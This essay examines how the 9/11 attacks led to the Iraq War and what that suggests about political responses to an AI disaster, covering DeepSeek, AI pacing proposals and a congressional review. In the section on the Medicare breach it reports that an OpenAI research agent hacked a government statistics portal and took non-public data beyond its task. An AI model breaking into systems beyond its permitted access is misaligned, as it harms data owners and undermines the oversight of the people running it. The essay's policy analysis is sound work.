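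If CB is right, the war's planners were pursuing a material interest, and it matters much less whose worldview the attacks seemed to support. Few historians go that far. History News Network's *Why We Went to War on Iraq* says the decision "wasn't about oil" and attributes it to fear of another attack. Neither of the schools described in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* treats oil as the main aim. Early talk of removing Saddam is also weak evidence for the oil explanation, because removing him was already official policy. CB concedes that the administration lacked a politically acceptable opportunity before September 2001, so even on this view the attacks opened a policy window, and the dispute is about the motives of the people who used it.

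Another commenter questioned whether the details were worth studying, arguing that the United States has fought many wars since 1945, that Iraq does not stand out among them, and that a good explanation should cover them all. Someone answered that Iraq was unusual because it was "entirely proactive". Korea, the Gulf War and arguably Vietnam were responses to aggression, they said, whereas Iraq was "an entrepreneurial war aimed at preventing a future problem". The first commenter offered the Bay of Pigs, Grenada, Panama and Vietnam as counterexamples, noting that the Gulf of Tonkin incident later turned out to be a poor justification for the war in Vietnam. The reply was that America intervened in Vietnam for a client state, and there was no "South Iraq" asking for soldiers. A further commenter said that the Kurdish north more or less was one, since the Kurds ran their own affairs under threat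 from Saddam and very much wanted American troops.

The objection is serious, because if America invades countries regularly, the September 11 attacks may have had little to do with the invasion of Iraq. But the counterexamples are mostly small. The Bay of Pigs used exiles, and the fighting in Grenada and Panama was over within weeks. They resemble the limited operation that Wolfowitz and Libby had in mind for Iraq in the 1990s. America's habit of invading countries might well have led to something like that without any shock, but it doesn't explain why America sent an army to occupy a country of some 25 million people.

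### Was the belief in the weapons reasonable?

One commenter called talk of "lies about WMD" a bit of a misdirection, arguing that Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had once had a nuclear programme, so concern about its weapons was legitimate even if it proved out of date. The reply was that Iraq's past did make suspicion reasonable, but the administration had claimed much stronger evidence than it had, partly because of groupthink and partly because it wanted to persuade. The two positions are compatible, and the intelligence inquiries support both.

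In the long comment, the reader also recalled that officials used the term WMD as a sleight of hand. They said there was evidence that Saddam had banned chemical weapons, and then said how bad it would be if he had nuclear ones. Listeners could easily become as confident about the nuclear weapons as about the chemical ones, although a nuclear bomb can do vastly more harm than a stock of mustard gas. This complicates the essay's claim that officials showed some scope sensitivity, because their public vocabulary hid differences of scale.

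The EA Forum's automatic summary reverses that claim. It also warns about factions with "extreme views", whereas Shlegeris wrote of responses that "seem extreme". Nobody in the thread corrected the summary.

### The puzzle of 2004

Shlegeris wondered why the mistake about the weapons did Bush so little harm in the 2004 election, and why Kerry did not make more of it. A commenter who voted that year said it had felt impossible for Democrats to oppose the war, because they would have been accused of not supporting the troops. People had wanted revenge, the invasion had gone quickly, and the worst of the occupation was still to come. Kerry also nearly won, perhaps because he had been careful. Another commenter blamed the war's opponents for calling Bush a war criminal and the war's supporters warmongers instead of trying to change minds. The writer of the long comment thought support faded slowly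 because people had backed the war for so many different reasons. Some wanted to spread democracy and others wanted to frighten America's enemies, and events discredited these hopes at different times. The same commenter thought much of the support was side-taking, and that going to war strengthened it.

Kerry was less timid than either Shlegeris or these commenters remember. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kerry Accuses President of ‘Historic’ Mistakes in Iraq*, he said in a speech six weeks before the election that Bush's two main reasons for war had been proved false, and accused him of "colossal failures of judgment". That is close to the message Shlegeris thinks he should have used. But in August Kerry had said he would still have voted to authorise force, even knowing that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Bush reminded voters of this on the day of the speech, and said that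 Kerry preferred "the stability of a dictatorship". Attacking the war was therefore possible but risky, especially for someone with Kerry's record.

It is also doubtful that the war hurt Bush so little. Karol and Miguel, in *The Electoral Cost of War* (2007), compared the change in his vote in each state since 2000 with the number of that state's soldiers killed or wounded. They estimate that the roughly 10,000 American casualties lost him nearly 2 per cent of the national vote. Because they compare states, they can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere, and they accept that the war might still have helped him overall. Other scholars disagree about whether it did. *Changing Horses in Wartime* concludes that Iraq did not directly win Bush votes but that the wider war on terrorism improved his image as a leader.

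Those casualties resulted from the fighting, but Shlegeris was asking about the false claim. A pollster, the Program on International Policy Attitudes (PIPA), had a better answer to that than any of the commenters. Its *The Separate Realities of Bush and Kerry Supporters* (2004) found that in mid-October 2004, after Duelfer had told Congress that there were no weapons, 72 per cent of Bush's supporters still believed that Iraq had possessed WMD or a major programme to develop them. PIPA also asked what America should have done if its intelligence agencies had concluded that Iraq was neither making WMD nor helping al-Qaeda. In *Three in Four Americans Say If Iraq Did Not Have WMD* (2004), 74 per cent of the public, and 58 per cent of Bush's supporters, said America should not have gone to war.

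These figures count against the idea that people stayed loyal because they had other reasons for supporting the war. Most of Bush's supporters said that the weapons and the link to al-Qaeda were essential reasons, and they kept supporting the war by continuing to believe that both existed. Shlegeris's assumption that it was "pretty clear" by the election that Iraq had no WMD holds for people who followed the inspectors' findings, but 57 per cent of Bush's supporters thought that Duelfer had found at least a major weapons programme.

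## Would a shock involving AI work the same way?

Most of the comments under Buck Shlegeris's essay are about Iraq, but a few readers ask whether a disaster involving AI would have the same political effects. One LessWrong reader thought the analogy good but imperfect. After the September 11 attacks, opposing the war sounded like proposing to do nothing about the attacks. The reader expected an AI disaster to have less moral force, because it would look like an accident, perhaps a reckless one, rather than the act of a clearly evil enemy. The reader compared it to the 2011 collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou, in China, and the 2018 collapse of a motorway bridge in Genoa, each of which killed about 40 people. Going by Wikipedia's article on the bridge, its collapse led to a lot of blame but no effort to invest more in infrastructure.

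Genoa is a worse example than it looks, because people did find a villain. Within days of the bridge collapse, the Italian government blamed the private company that ran the motorway and threatened to cancel its concession, and in 2022 a state-led consortium bought control of the company. A change of ownership is not the obvious remedy for a badly maintained bridge. People would find a villain at least as easily after an AI accident, since a handful of rich, well-known companies build the most capable systems. The lack of a foreign enemy would probably limit how much force the public will accept, but a government doesn't need one to regulate a company.

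The comment also leaves out Shlegeris's own example of extreme misuse, in which somebody does harm on purpose. After such an attack, the mood might well resemble that of 2001. Another reader feared that an AI catastrophe could bring a new "Patriot Act" that went much deeper than the first. In that case, the security services might gain more than the people worried about AI takeover.

### When shocks change policy

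Research on focusing events suggests which AI disasters might open a policy window. Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or hints at greater harm to come, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. One LessWrong reader thought the biggest non-existential risk from AI was persuasion, meaning systems that flatter people and manipulate what they buy and how they vote. If the reader is right, the worst harm short of catastrophe may never open a policy window, because it would build up slowly instead of happening on a particular day.

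According to John Kingdon's theory, policy changes when officials can't ignore a problem, someone has a workable solution ready, and the politics are favourable. These develop separately, and advocates often have their solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to. If so, an indirect response to a crisis is unsurprising, which supports the first of Shlegeris's two inferences about AI. But the conditions are demanding, and many shocks don't meet them.

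People who work on AI risk often talk about a "warning shot", an AI incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger while there is still time to act on it. Nuclear power has had at least two warning shots of its own. In March 1979, a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people fled. American regulators overhauled operator training and emergency planning, and utilities cancelled many planned reactors, some already in trouble over cost. Other governments studied the accident but signed no agreements in response. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, governments agreed on two conventions within five months, one on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other deal with them.

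Chernobyl's fallout had crossed Europe and its source was clear. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts and treaty drafters, and the Soviet Union was a member. The ozone layer was a similar case. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then, the UN had a framework for negotiation and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes to sell. Covid did far more damage than either, but governments argued about where the virus came from and took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and the United States did not join it.

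An AI disaster would probably look more like covid in this respect. Investigators might not be able to say whether the model, the company that deployed it or a user was responsible. No international body for AI has the nuclear agency's standing, and the United States and China each want to stay ahead of the other. These obstacles make a treaty after a warning shot unlikely. They are a much weaker objection to Shlegeris's argument, which is about what a faction inside one government might do. The United States invaded Iraq on disputed evidence and over the objections of several allies. Treaties also don't always require a disaster, since governments agreed the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties without one.

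### DeepSeek and the question of who gains

In the EA Forum comments on Buck Shlegeris's post, Dylan Matthews asked which faction an event involving AI empowers, the same question he had asked about Iraq. His main example was the DeepSeek shock. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that was not far behind the best American ones and seemed to have been trained with much less computing power. Many people argued, reasonably in Matthews's view, that this made computing power more valuable and American controls on exporting advanced chips more important. He thought the shock had nonetheless helped "the laissez-faire faction" and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, by making President Biden's policies look feckless.

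Matthews's question is worth asking about other events too, as are three from Shlegeris's takeaways: whether the response was direct, whether elites or the public drove it, and whether the government carried it out well. DeepSeek and the next two cases were much smaller than September 11, and nobody seems to have died in any of them, so they offer some evidence of how governments react to a scare but very little of how governments would react to a catastrophe.

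American chip policy after DeepSeek only partly supports Matthews, because Huang's side won eventually but not at first. In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened controls, in line with the logical argument, by restricting sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. In May it withdrew a Biden rule that would have capped chip exports to much of the world. In July, days before Matthews wrote his comment, it said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 to China after all. By the end of the year it had agreed to sales of a much stronger chip, the H200.

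It is harder to say that DeepSeek was the reason. Donald Trump returned to office on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, and he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI within hours. An election had already empowered the people who disliked Biden's policies. Huang also lobbied Trump in person, and the H20 decision came during trade talks in which China could withhold rare-earth minerals. The public had little part in any of this. The execution was also inconsistent, since the government banned the H20 in April and allowed it in July.

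Matthews also mentioned "MechaHitler", the name that xAI's chatbot Grok gave itself in July 2025 during a series of antisemitic posts. That shock embarrassed the company but didn't empower anybody, and about a week later the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent did something much closer to what people who fear AI takeover have warned about. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public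 data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September by emailing an address meant for public tip-offs. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

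The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gained more than any other politician. Michelle Grattan (2026), in *When rogue AI agent 'scaled a fence', it reinforced Albanese's case*, judged that the breach had strengthened his existing argument for tough guardrails. Within days he was also citing further intrusions by AI agents as grounds for global standards, according to The Queenslander's *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). This is the pattern Shlegeris describes, except that Albanese already ran the government. The breach gave him a better argument for something he already wanted, much as the September 11 attacks did for advocates of regime change in Iraq.

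The government's response has addressed the breach fairly directly. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident, though it did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another is to develop options for a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. A reporting deadline would address what went wrong, since OpenAI took almost twelve weeks to tell anyone. The government also plans to create an AI safety regulator, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported the same day. That plan goes beyond the breach, but by much less than the invasion of Iraq went beyond the September 11 attacks.

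Part of the reason is that an AI system in Australia had acted on its own, so officials who worried about rogue agents could respond directly to the incident. In the scenario Shlegeris imagined, people misuse AI, and that empowers those who worry about AI acting on its own, even though the misuse isn't an example of what they worry about.

Officials and ministers drove the response. They knew about the breach before the public did, and the tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce it first. It is too early to say how well they will carry out their plans. A headline such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) overstates what the government has done. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date,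 and that the government does not plan to legislate until 2027. A reporting duty will also help less if reports go to an inbox that someone checks only once a day.

### Autumn 2026

The third shock came in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public attention to AI risk. The resignation was probably not a focusing event by Birkland's definition, because the harm Coxon warned of would fall on everyone rather than on an identifiable place or group. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, in a passage that appears to be about Coxon, complained that several national outlets had given far too much prominence to dire predictions from a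 junior newcomer. The complaint has some merit, because a resignation shows what one employee believes and is weak evidence about the systems themselves. Coxon's warning came in the same month as the Medicare disclosure, so it is hard to say how much of the alarm each caused.

The most detailed proposal that followed came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company Coxon had just accused. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he set out legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was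 using regulation for its own benefit. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to pursue a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

The alarm brought more attention to the critics outside the laboratories, who in September might have seemed the faction it would empower. But Amodei had a worked-out proposal and access to legislators, and on the theory that governments in a crisis adopt whatever ideas are already available, those advantages matter more than having raised the alarm. Sacks raises the natural worry that a company helping to write the rules after a scare may choose ones it can live with more easily than its rivals can. That doesn't show the rules are bad, and a delay before each new generation of models would burden Anthropic too.

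These proposals are indirect in Shlegeris's sense because they address an intelligence explosion that has not happened. Elites drove them, with public anxiety in the background. None had become law by early December, so it is too early to judge their execution.

### "The next 9/11"

American politicians have also made the comparison with September 11. For the 25th anniversary, the House Intelligence Committee produced its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), which revisits the work of the official inquiry into the attacks. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report* (2026) estimates that about a tenth of the review concerns AI. In the review, members of both parties warned that the next 9/11 "might not look like 9/11" and quoted testimony from Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. The commission had blamed a "failure of imagination" for the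 attacks, and Buchanan said that AI presents a similar challenge because it is advancing faster than institutions are adapting and private companies hold the most important information.

The committee fears that advanced models will make it much easier for terrorists to build weapons of mass destruction. It offers a vague remedy, asking intelligence agencies and policymakers to "carefully consider" how to keep AI tools from rogue actors. In the same recommendation, it urges the agencies to adopt advanced AI faster themselves. Buchanan also told the committee that the United States should keep its lead in AI and deny China these capabilities. A fear of terrorism could thus turn into a case for racing China, which is a much older preference in Washington than worry about AI-assisted terrorists.

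The committee is inconsistent on Iraq. It cites the pressure on intelligence agencies to link Saddam Hussein to al-Qaeda and says they must guard against groupthink and political influence. But for sabotage and other hostile acts short of war, it recommends an approach that "lowers the bar on evidentiary proof" of a foreign government's intentions. This recommendation is not about AI, but officials who reasoned this way about Iraq's weapons were wrong.

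Sean Lawson, who has written a book on exaggerated fears of cyberattack, thinks the committee has learned the wrong lesson. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, Lawson (2026) argues that the attacks exposed an overactive imagination. In the late 1990s, he says, American officials were preoccupied with exotic threats such as biological and cyber terrorism, and could not decide which to concentrate on. In 1999, as an intern at a research centre on chemical and biological weapons, he wrote up incidents involving Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway. The cult also tried to use anthrax and failed, because biological weapons are very hard to make and spread. Lawson finds the same two fears in current warnings. Philip Bobbitt, a former official in the Clinton White House, wrote in The New York Times on the eve of the anniversary that America faces predictable attacks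 with cyberweapons and germs designed by AI.

Lawson is persuasive about the 1990s, and his point also fits what came after. The September 11 hijackers used knives, but within months the vice president was worrying about smallpox. The fear of exotic weapons persisted after an attack that had involved none, and then helped to justify the Iraq War. It is less clear that the argument carries over to AI. Aum Shinrikyo failed for lack of skill, and the committee fears that AI models will supply that skill. Past failures by terrorists are good evidence of how hard the task is for people without such help. The fear of cyberattacks is also less speculative than it was in 1999, now that an AI agent has broken into a government portal while looking up medical spending.

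### Plans for the day after

Commenting on Shlegeris's post, David Manheim thought the key lesson was to invest in clear plans for governing AI after a warning shot. He said there was "very little good work on the topic" despite its potential value. When another reader asked how to get better plans, he suggested persuading funders to pay for them, including draft treaties, with the work ideally done somewhere prestigious.

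A reply brought up the State Department's Future of Iraq project. Before the invasion, the department brought together more than 200 Iraqi exiles and other experts, whose working groups covered subjects from electricity to the courts and filled 13 volumes. The Pentagon, which took charge of the occupation, largely ignored their work, and Rumsfeld had the project's director removed from the team preparing to govern Iraq. The volumes were more like working papers than a plan anyone could carry out, so using them might not have saved the occupation. Still, the State Department's considerable prestige did not help, because the department had lost the argument about who would be in charge.

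That experience suggests that two efforts since Manheim's comment are more promising than another think-tank report. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of the signatories work where such tools would have to operate. The Australian review came only after an incident, and it dealt mostly with cyber incidents. But it was run by those who would have to use the plan next time: the prime minister's department, the cyber security coordinator, the country's AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, which had missed the email.
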